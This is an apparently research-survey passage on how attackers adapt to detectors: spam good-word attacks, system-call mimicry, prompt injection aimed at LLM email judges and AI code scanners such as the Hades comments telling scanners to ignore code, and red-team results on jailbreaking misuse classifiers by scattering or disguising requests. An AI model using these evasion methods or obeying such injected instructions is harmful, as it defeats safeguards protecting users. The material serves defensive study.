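With d = 0.91, roughly GPT-4's detection rate on the rewritten scams, and 20 recipients at one company, the chance that at least one email evades detection is 85%. The 20 emails would cost about 80 cents. So a detection rate that sounds high for a single message can offer little protection against a campaign.

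Misses are not independent if all the versions share a trace that the detector uses. If all 20 emails come from the same mismatched domain and the detector checks domains, it will probably catch all of them or none, and further rewording does not help the attacker. An average detection rate does not show this practical advantage of an invariant feature.

### Which features survived

Whether a feature captures patterns or intent does not predict these results well. Word frequencies kept working on the DataPhish rewrites, and text signatures caught all 200 programs. Persuasion, which many detectors treat as a sign of malicious intent, remained in the phishing but stopped distinguishing it from legitimate email. Many of the messages that got through lacked the usual phrases for requesting a login, even though the rewriting was meant to keep the request.

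A better guide is what the rewriter was free to change and had a reason to change. Hortea and colleagues did not let the rewriter change the names that their signatures matched. Afane and colleagues changed only the subject and the text, so a check of the sender's address would have given the same result before and after. This fits the earlier result for PiMRef, whose check of the sending domain held up well against invitations written by GPT-4o. Keeping the same address is realistic for an attacker with one domain and a language model, but not for one who can hijack an account.

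The best evidence for classifying emails by their goal is that GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost about half as much performance as the word-based classifiers on the same rewritten scams. This evidence is limited because the scams were rewritten without knowledge of how either model classified emails, and the harmless emails were not rewritten.

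## How attackers adapt to detectors of goals and plausibility

An attacker who can find out what a detector looks for can rewrite a message with less guesswork. Spammers learned this long before language models, and research on early spam filters shows that attackers can learn a lot about a filter from its verdicts.

### Adding good words to spam

A spammer can keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words that the filter associates with legitimate email. Lowd and Meek tested this attack on two filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. One was a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as independent evidence, and the other used logistic regression. Both were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004.

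To compare attacks, they rescaled each filter's scores so that the median blocked spam message was 1 unit above the threshold. If each added word lowers the score by v on average, 1/v words will get half of the blocked spam into the inbox. With v = 0.05, the spammer needs 20 words.

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because a lot of spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary text but rare in spam worked well, even for a spammer with no access to the filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words. The spammer edited a message until the filter only just blocked it, so that adding one good word would get it through, and then tried candidate words.

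| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Logistic regression: words added | Logistic regression: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Keeps any word that helps | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searches for the most helpful words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Before the attack, the logistic regression filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false positive rate. But it gave a few words very large weights, so a spammer who could test it could beat it more easily.

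Nearly 69,000 test messages add less than 1% to a campaign of 10 million emails. But if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, Lowd and Meek think even 10,000 tests might be too many.

The most helpful words let the simulated spammer get 87% of previously blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter and almost 100% past the logistic regression filter. After the researchers retrained the filters on data that included such messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the simulated spammer kept using the old word list. A real spammer would search for a new one, so retraining works as a defence only if it is faster than that search.

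Lowd and Meek were less hopeful about other defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but they pointed out that a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into plausible sentences. This was speculative when they wrote, but it is now trivial to do. A filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose, but the spammer could repeat each test and average the results.

Good-word attacks can get past intent-level detectors without removing anything from the message. A detector may correctly recognise a request for a password and still let the email through because the attacker has added enough reassuring features to outweigh it. An invariant feature is therefore only useful if the attacker can't offset it by adding others.

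### Imitating a normal program

Behaviour-based detectors seem to track intent more closely than word filters do, because an intruder can't do much damage without making the computer do something. One such detector, pH, monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. It learns which sequences of six consecutive calls occur in normal use and treats any other sequence as suspicious.

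Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried to make a published attack on a file-transfer server look normal to pH, which detected the original version. They wrote a program that searches for a sequence of system calls that contains the calls the attack needs, in the right order, and in which every run of six calls already occurs in normal use. The program can fill the gaps with nearly any call, because a call with invalid arguments fails harmlessly but pH still records it.

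The first search found nothing because three of the attack's calls always produced an unfamiliar run. Wagner and Soto therefore changed the attack to add a new administrator account to the password file instead of opening an interactive session for the intruder. The program then found a sequence in which eight calls carried out the attack and more than a hundred others were padding. This sequence contained no unfamiliar runs, so making pH more sensitive would not have helped. Once the search program existed, finding the sequence took a few hours.

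The intrusion detector pH shows that a detector can monitor behaviour without detecting intent. It recorded the name of each system call but not its arguments, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. It also ignored whether a call succeeded. Wagner and Soto recommend recording both and keeping the list of normal behaviour as short as possible, though they did not test these changes.

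The change of plan also showed that opening an interactive session was only one way to gain lasting control of the computer, though it had looked like the purpose of the attack. A defender who treats a replaceable step as the goal will overestimate how stable the feature is.

The experiment shows that imitation is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. It covered one attack on one program, and Wagner and Soto checked the sequence with a stricter detector related to pH instead of running the finished attack. Later detectors also recorded where in the program each system call came from. In response, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues automated imitation against these detectors in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*.

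### Four responses to an intent-level detector

An attacker can respond to a detector of goals in four main ways. In all four, the attacker still wants the same password or data, so the goal claim holds. But each response breaks either the trace claim, that every version of the attack leaves evidence in the detector's input, or the reading claim, that the detector recognises that evidence.

| Response | Example | Claim that fails | Cost to the attacker |
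|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the evidence of the goal | The email offers meeting notes, and only the linked page asks for a password | Trace claim, if the detector sees only the email | Little effort, but some victims may give up at the extra step |
| Supply a false but plausible reason | A contract renewal comes from a domain that matches its link | Reading claim, or the trace claim if the detector relied on a mismatch | About $10 a year for a domain |
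| Spread the goal over several steps | One file starts the malware and another contains the harmful code | Trace claim, if the detector checks each file separately | More engineering, and the attack fails if one part is missing |
| Influence the model that makes the judgement | A comment in the code instructs AI scanners to ignore what follows | Reading claim | Almost nothing, but the added text may attract attention |

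The Hades campaign, which hit the public repository of Python software in June 2026, shows how attackers can spread the goal over several steps. The malware stole developers' login details. SecurityWeek reports that in one variant, the part that starts the malware no longer came bundled with the harmful code and instead searched for it in the places where Python looks for installed software. A scanner that examined only the starting part would find a program that looks for a file and runs it, as many harmless programs do.

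The parts still have to combine on the victim's computer, so a defender could recover the trace by installing them all in one sandbox. This takes longer than scanning a file, and the defender has to know which parts belong together. Wagner and Soto describe a similar trick in which an intruder splits an attack between two processes that the detector monitors separately.

### When the decision rule becomes the target

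The best measurements concern false but plausible reasons. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) presents PhishNChips, a benchmark in which language models act as email assistants and decide whether to follow a link. Eleven models judged 2,000 emails under each of ten system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any email), for a total of 220,000 verdicts. Half the emails were phishing. A language model wrote the text, and the phishing links came from public lists of real phishing sites.

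One of the prompts calls a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's domain the most reliable sign of phishing, but the two domains matched in 73 of the phishing emails. The table shows averages over all the models.

| Prompt | Ordinary phishing that got through | Matching-domain phishing that got through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 45.1% | 18.8% | 23% |
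| Check whether the domains match | 15.4% | 56.9% | About 8% |
| Put security first | 6.9% | 3.4% | 57% |

The rule greatly improved detection of ordinary phishing, but it made the models worse at detecting the matching-domain emails. More than half of those emails got through with the rule, although the models caught most of them when they had only minimal instructions.

The models' explanations support this. Litvak searched 281 of the longer responses in which a model had let through an email with matching domains. The match was cited as evidence of legitimacy in 98% of these responses according to the paper's text, but in 65% according to its table. In about a tenth of the responses, the model noticed something odd, such as a strange web address, but dismissed it because the domains matched.

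Susceptibility varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini missed 69.9% of matching-domain phishing, up from 1.3% of ordinary phishing. Qwen 3 missed only 5.5% of matching-domain phishing, but it also blocked 43% of legitimate email, even with the optimised prompt that suited it best. Its low miss rate may therefore mostly reflect a tendency to block email of any kind.

The rule in PhishNChips compares two domains that the attacker chooses, so an attacker who guesses the rule can satisfy it by registering one domain and using it for both purposes. PiMRef instead relies on an outside record of who owns which domain.

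Legitimate senders also break the rule often, such as when they share a document stored on another company's service. In PhishNChips, 98.4% of the legitimate emails had matching domains, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.

The experiment simulates an attacker who already knows the rule, so it can't show how easily a real one would discover it. Litvak also made up the sender addresses. Some of the links may have led to hacked or shared websites from which the phisher could not have sent email. A phisher could avoid that problem by registering a new domain.

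### Repairing the rule

Litvak then tried a prompt that still has the model check for a match but also lets it block an email if something else looks suspicious. The change helped ten of the eleven models, but its drawbacks varied widely among them.

| Model | Matching-domain phishing caught with the original rule | Caught with the repaired rule | Legitimate email blocked with the repaired rule |
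|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.8% | 57.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% | 76.7% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.2% | 84.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3 | 94.5% | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 95.9% | 67.6% |

No model in the table caught more than 80% of these emails while blocking less than 10% of legitimate email. A defender who changes the prompt therefore has to measure both rates again on the model in use.

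Litvak tested the repaired prompt further by rerunning ten matching-domain emails that had fooled three of the models. Nine got past GPT-4o-mini, nine past Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven past Grok 4.1. Litvak interprets this as evidence of a limit on what prompts can achieve. The rates are weak evidence, because the emails were chosen for having already got through once.

The models' stated reasons are more convincing evidence. GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established", though it couldn't look up the domain's age or owner. The repaired prompt also included a question about whether the email requested anything sensitive, but these emails only invited the reader to look at a proposal or some notes. The request for a password was on the linked page.

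Litvak suggested giving the model tools to check a domain's age and open the link safely, but did not test them. Checking the age should at least force phishers to buy domains well in advance or take over old ones. Opening the link could reveal the login form that the email leaves out.

### Instructions to the judge

A language model that judges an email also reads any instructions the attacker has put in it. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, compared such prompt injection with ordinary rewriting. They selected 189 phishing emails that three models had all detected, and used GPT-4o to reword them in polished business language. They then added one of six short texts to each reworded email, such as a false claim that a security system had already approved it. In a separate test, they added a single instruction to 1,000 original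 phishing emails. The table shows the share of emails that each model labelled safe.

| Emails | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 reworded emails | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| The same emails with each of the six texts added | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 original emails with one instruction added | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |

For GPT-4o and Claude, fewer of the reworded emails got through with the added texts than without them, perhaps because assurances that an email is safe look suspicious.

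Grok's 12.3% is the highest rate for injected text, but it may overstate the effect. Hasan and colleagues do not report how many of those 1,000 emails Grok missed before they added the instruction. Grok's overall accuracy on the set the emails came from was only 88%, so some of the apparent successes may be emails it would have missed anyway. The paper's conclusion mentions attack success rates of 10% to 40%, which its results don't support.

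These low rates shouldn't reassure defenders too much, because the researchers wrote the texts in advance and did not revise them after seeing which ones failed. An adaptive attacker would drop the five worst texts and keep improving the best.

Hasan and colleagues also translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Translation didn't help phishing get through, although with only nine phishing emails per language, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Translation did cause many false alarms, with Claude flagging 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other three languages. A defender who loosened the threshold to reduce these false alarms might let more attacks through.

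### Malware and email written for AI scanners

Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished piece of malware, uploaded to a scanning service in June 2025, that contained text instructing AI tools to report that they had found nothing. The instruction failed when the researchers tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis.

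Two months later, a phishing email aimed at Gmail users combined a familiar warning about an expiring password with hidden text that seemed to target automated analysis. *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* (Cyber Security News, 2025) describes the text as a prompt injection meant to evade detection, while *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) calls it a possible injection. It is unclear whether the text changed any scanner's verdict.

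The attackers in the Hades campaign instead used text aimed at AI models that inspect code. The security company Zscaler (2026) dates the first use of this text to 8 June 2026. According to *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), the attackers began a malicious file with 99 lines of comments about biological and nuclear weapons. A computer skips comments when it runs the code, but a language model asked to inspect the file may refuse to read on. StepSecurity, another security company, found that the text also included instructions for models to ignore the code below it.

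This probably didn't help the attackers much. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of publication, and that the attackers uploaded them with an unusual tool, which was an immediate warning sign. The quick response shows that the text didn't stop every defender, but it doesn't show whether a language model read the file and resisted the text. A Plushcap summary credits the security firm Socket's AI detector with identifying a Hades attack, but that attack seems to belong to an earlier wave, before the attackers added the text.

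An analysis quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, concludes that the trick could disrupt a scanner that feeds the start of a file straight to a language model. Conventional code analysis and behavioural rules still work. *A JavaScript Comment* treats the attack as a success but doesn't name a scanner that it defeated. It cites an experiment by the security company CrowdStrike in which a short injected text led one AI coding tool to overlook malicious code. The method can evidently work on some tools, but there is little evidence that it helped Hades.

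Hidden text in email is much more common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes over a million retail-themed phishing emails that contained random text in a font of size zero. The recipient sees a normal message, but the hidden text breaks up telltale phrases in the underlying code that a filter reads. Spammers developed this trick against keyword filters, and Barracuda warns that it can also shift a language model's assessment of an email's intent. The size of the campaign shows that the trick is easy to use at scale, but it isn't evidence that the trick fools language models.

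### Defending the judge

The most direct defence against hidden text is to judge the email as the recipient sees it. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* recommends this, and PiMRef does it by reading the text from an image of the message. The attacker can't hide the request from this kind of detector without also hiding it from the victim.

Hidden text can also be a warning sign. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and other email threats than in legitimate email. Attackers can avoid this sign by leaving out the hidden text, but then it can't interfere with the detector's analysis of the message. Legitimate senders also hide text, so a filter that blocked every email containing it would cause false alarms.

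For code, *A JavaScript Comment* proposes three changes:

- **Separate the comments from the code.** Conventional tools analyse the code, and the language model receives the comments marked as untrusted material.
- **Treat a refusal as an alarm.** If the model refuses to inspect a file, the scanner sends it for other checks instead of ending the analysis.
- **Combine several sources of evidence.** The language model helps to explain what the other tools find but doesn't decide alone whether a file is malicious.

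These proposals are sensible, but the article reports no test of them. Separating out comments would not stop an attacker from putting the same text in a part of the program that runs, as happened in the 2025 malware. Sending refused files for other checks would remove the main benefit that the Hades text gives an attacker, but it could also create extra work, because the model might refuse to inspect a harmless biology package that mentions dangerous pathogens.

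## Red-team results for classifiers that guard language models

AI companies also face adaptive attackers, because users can reword a request that a chatbot refuses and try again. Many companies therefore run a misuse classifier, a model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and flags harmful use. Some pay outsiders to attack these classifiers, which is called red-teaming. The results show how well detectors of harmful content work against determined attackers.

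### Turning written rules into training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses written rules to generate examples of requests for help with chemical weapons, because a company can't wait until it has collected thousands of real ones.

1. The researchers write a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the first list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the second includes high-school chemistry and common medications.
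2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Language models paraphrase and translate the examples, add known jailbreaking techniques, and generate new attacks.
4. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this, plus a pool of ordinary harmless requests.

The list of permitted content is essential for keeping false alarms down. A question about household chemicals uses many of the same words as a question about chemical weapons, so including both pushes the classifier to learn something other than vocabulary. The third step applies fixed rewriting to the training data instead of the test data, which teaches the classifier to ignore disguises that the researchers thought of. Covering a new threat requires only new rules and another round of generation. But synthetic examples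 can contain cues of their own, as the experiments with probes showed.

### What each classifier sees

| Classifier | What it reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request | A request whose harmful part is disguised |
| Output | The model's answer | An answer that makes sense only next to the request |
| Whole-exchange | The request and the answer together | A goal spread over separate conversations |

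Users can easily invent a stated purpose, but someone who wants instructions has to get them out of the model in some form, so harmful content in the output is close to a conserved feature. However, an output classifier judges what the text would let someone do, not what the reader plans to do with it, so it will also block a real toxicologist who asks for the same details.

The output classifier also has to work quickly, because users read an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and let p_t be the estimate after t tokens. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

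λ × L_next + L(y, p_1) + L(y, p_2) + … + L(y, p_T).

L penalises wrong estimates. L_next, the usual next-token prediction loss, helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. Summing the penalties over all positions rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early, before the user has read most of it.

### Universal jailbreaks

Getting one bad answer out of a model is much easier than getting useful help with a weapon, so Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks. These are ways of prompting that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produce highly detailed, specific harmful information. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe.

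The reasoning is that a person without training can't spot a wrong answer or fill in a missing step, so they need help that is reliable, detailed and nearly complete. This requirement defines what a successful attacker must obtain, which the robustness claim needs in order to be testable. It also sets a high bar for attackers. A classifier could stop every universal jailbreak and still let through the help needed by a trained chemist who is stuck on two steps.

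### Thousands of hours against the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the attacker got answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

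No red-teamer got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six answered with about the same level of detail. One apparent success came from an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The 4,720 hours were spread over 405 people, an average of about 12 hours each. Some participants surely spent much longer, but a total made up of many short efforts is weak evidence of what one skilled person could do in a month.

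The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

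The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports two good results together, but they come from different systems. The system that faced thousands of hours of human attacks was not the one with the low refusal rate.

### What broke the first version

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported red-team attacks on a practical version of the same design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The red-teamers reported that these jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find.

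The lower refusal rate may explain why attackers broke this system and not the prototype. But the classifiers, the guarded model and the questions had also changed, and the attackers had had another year to learn.

The successful attacks fell into two groups. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a longer text so that the input classifier did not flag it. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it was meaningless to anyone who hadn't read the request. In both cases the attacker's goal was unchanged, but neither classifier received the whole trace.

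Disguising an attack can reduce the model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguised attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% without the attacks, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about 15%. A test that counted only attacks that preserved at least 80% of that advantage would have excluded both. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gap between the two attacks suggests attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

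The researchers' main change was to replace the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the request. A request split into scattered parts often becomes recognisable once the model's answer starts to combine them, and a code word is easier to interpret when the classifier has also read the text that introduced it. The researchers gave the existing input classifier the whole exchange to read, without special training. That classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

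### Making the second version affordable

Running the larger classifier on every answer increased the computation required by half. The researchers reduced it with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The saving is easy to work out. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about a third of a unit. About 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing, and passes on 5.5% of traffic. The average cost is then about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the cascade's. For those exchanges, the verdict depends on a weighted average of the two scores:

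final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. Combining it with another classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
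| Whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it answers more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a jailbreak that answered all eight. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

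The final system clearly uses less compute than the older design, but the drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. In their own comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one. These rates are also averages over all users. Most people never ask about toxins, so the refusals probably fall on a small number of chemists and biologists, who may be refused often.

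The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. Together, the three newer systems had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Some improvement is therefore likely, although the bounty rules and the questions also changed. The data can't show that the final system is more robust than the cascade before it, because even at the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce fewer than two high-risk jailbreaks.

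According to a footnote, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme is a good way to find a detector's weaknesses, but it does not show the most that a determined expert can do.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who goes second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most tests of such defences are too easy because they usually reuse a fixed list of old attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences against automated attacks that propose a prompt, check the result and revise the prompt, and against more than 500 people in an online competition. Attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero in the originally reported tests.

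| Type of defence | Number tested | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Success rates above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | Success rates of 96% to 100% |
| Filter models | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know about | 2 | 95% against one; the other gave no real protection |

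Only four of the defences tested resemble the detectors discussed here. They are all filter models: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard, which did best. The headline attack success rate of more than 90% against most defences also covers prompts and training methods, which don't classify anything. The automated attack received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and a company doesn't have to reveal those scores. But human attackers succeeded too, 123 times in the strictest setting.

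These results concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers that detect weapons-related content. Three of the four filters are small models trained on known attacks and harmless prompts, so they may have learned the typical phrasing of an injection.

Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary office notices, such as a company policy requiring an extra step. Nasr and colleagues say that a filter could not block these without flagging many more harmless texts. The same sentence could appear in a real policy, so whether it is harmful depends on who wrote it and whether the user wants it carried out. Because the text doesn't contain that information, even a larger filter that understood the sentence perfectly would face the same difficulty. Harmful chemistry is different because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous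 whoever wrote them.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defender who had tried only the automated search would have overestimated those defences.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and tested only whether each defence could be beaten. They did not try to measure how much effort an attacker would need. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day isn't secure in the strict sense. That standard is reasonable for cryptography, but whether it suits a misuse classifier depends on who the attackers are and what a day on that cluster costs them.

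### A goal divided among separate requests

A whole-exchange classifier can reassemble a request that an attacker has scattered through one conversation, but not one split across several, because it never processes those conversations together. *Magnet* gives a case study of this kind of split, in which a site migration, a password-reset email and a clean-up of demo content add up to a phishing kit.

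Each piece can look innocent even to a perfect reader, because far more harmless users than attackers may make the same request. To use invented numbers, suppose one user in a million is building such a kit and makes all three requests, while one harmless user in a thousand makes any given one of them. Only about one in a thousand of the people making that request would then be an attacker, so blocking them all would cause about a thousand false alarms for every attack stopped.

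The three requests together are far more informative. If harmless users made them independently, only one in a billion would make all three, and 99.9% of the people who did would be attackers. But real requests aren't independent. A web developer might need all three in the same week. If one harmless user in 100,000 does, the share of attackers among people who make all three drops to 9%, so linking requests helps but doesn't give clear evidence of harm.

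A company can also link requests only when it can attribute them to the same person. It can't see what someone asks a competitor's model or works out alone, and keeping long histories to search for patterns reduces users' privacy.

The danger of attackers splitting a harmful request across separate contexts varies by subject. Making a chemical weapon involves some steps that hardly anyone else needs help with, so an answer about one of those steps is incriminating by itself. Phishing kits and many hacking tools, however, consist almost entirely of parts with legitimate uses. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that divide a request within a single context, so their results provide little evidence about this danger.

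### What it costs to break a deployed model

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The time needed differed greatly between two tests of biological misuse. In one, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. In the other, on a system released six months later, it took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak.

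That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it comes from two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request, even from the same model, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. It suggests that subjects with few honest uses may be easier to defend, which fits the argument about divided goals. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the progress to the work companies put into their defences.

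Seven hours is also much less than the thousands of hours the bounty hunters spent. The two figures needn't conflict, since AISI did not name the system it tested and its testers break safeguards professionally. The comparison shows how strongly the measured effort depends on who attacks. Automation reduces that effort further, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

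Later in 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That sum is a lower limit on the cost of breaking them. It also reflects all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so it doesn't measure the effect of the classifiers alone.

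According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access to it because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 tries against the first model or 12 against the second. One success is far from a universal jailbreak, but safeguards that fail this often would give poor protection if the company let people keep trying.

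### Broken in principle or expensive to break

AISI broke every system it tested, and Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters most of the time. One reading of these results is that misuse classifiers don't work. The results refute the claim that no practical rewrite of a harmful request can escape detection.

The measurements by AISI and FAR.AI also support a second reading, that the classifiers have made attacks take much more effort. This reading is more useful because the invariance claim that matters in practice is about how much effort an attack takes. But it is easy to overstate, for three reasons.

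Attackers can share a universal jailbreak. If a hundred people use one that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $140 per person. The cost of discovery therefore protects a model only if the company notices the jailbreak and repairs the classifier before the jailbreak spreads. Such repairs work only when the company runs the model on its own servers, because users who can download the weights can switch the classifier off.

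Attackers can also switch to another model. Someone who finds Claude Fable 5 too expensive to break can spend $300 breaking a weaker target, and loses only the difference in capability between the two models. A strong classifier on one model may therefore shift misuse to other models without preventing it, unless that model can do something harmful that the others can't.

A cost of fourteen thousand dollars is too much for a bored teenager and for most small-time fraudsters, but not for a well-funded group that wants a weapon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would help separate these cases. The framework would grade each jailbreak by how much it lets people do, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already grade software flaws. Such a grade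 would be more informative than the word "broken", which covers both a single bad answer and a working recipe.

A more capable model also raises the payoff V in the formula for the attacker's best reply, so a classifier that deterred attackers last year may not deter them this year, even if it is no easier to fool. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. As Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei does not specify whether they missed too many attacks or blocked too many honest users.

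## Deciding how far to rely on the detector

Area under time summarises how a detector's performance changes over time, but not how much effort an attacker needs to evade it. To measure that effort, a defender can fix the false positive rate and plot the detection rate against the money, edits or test messages available to the attacker.

### Detection rate against attacker budget

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) plots the performance of eight spam filters against the maximum number of words a simulated spammer could add or disguise in each message. The filters used two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and the spammer knew every weight in them. When the spammer could change no words, all eight filters performed about equally well. As the limit rose, they got worse at very different rates, and each became useless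 somewhere between 30 and 50 words. Logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary was the best at every limit, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed.

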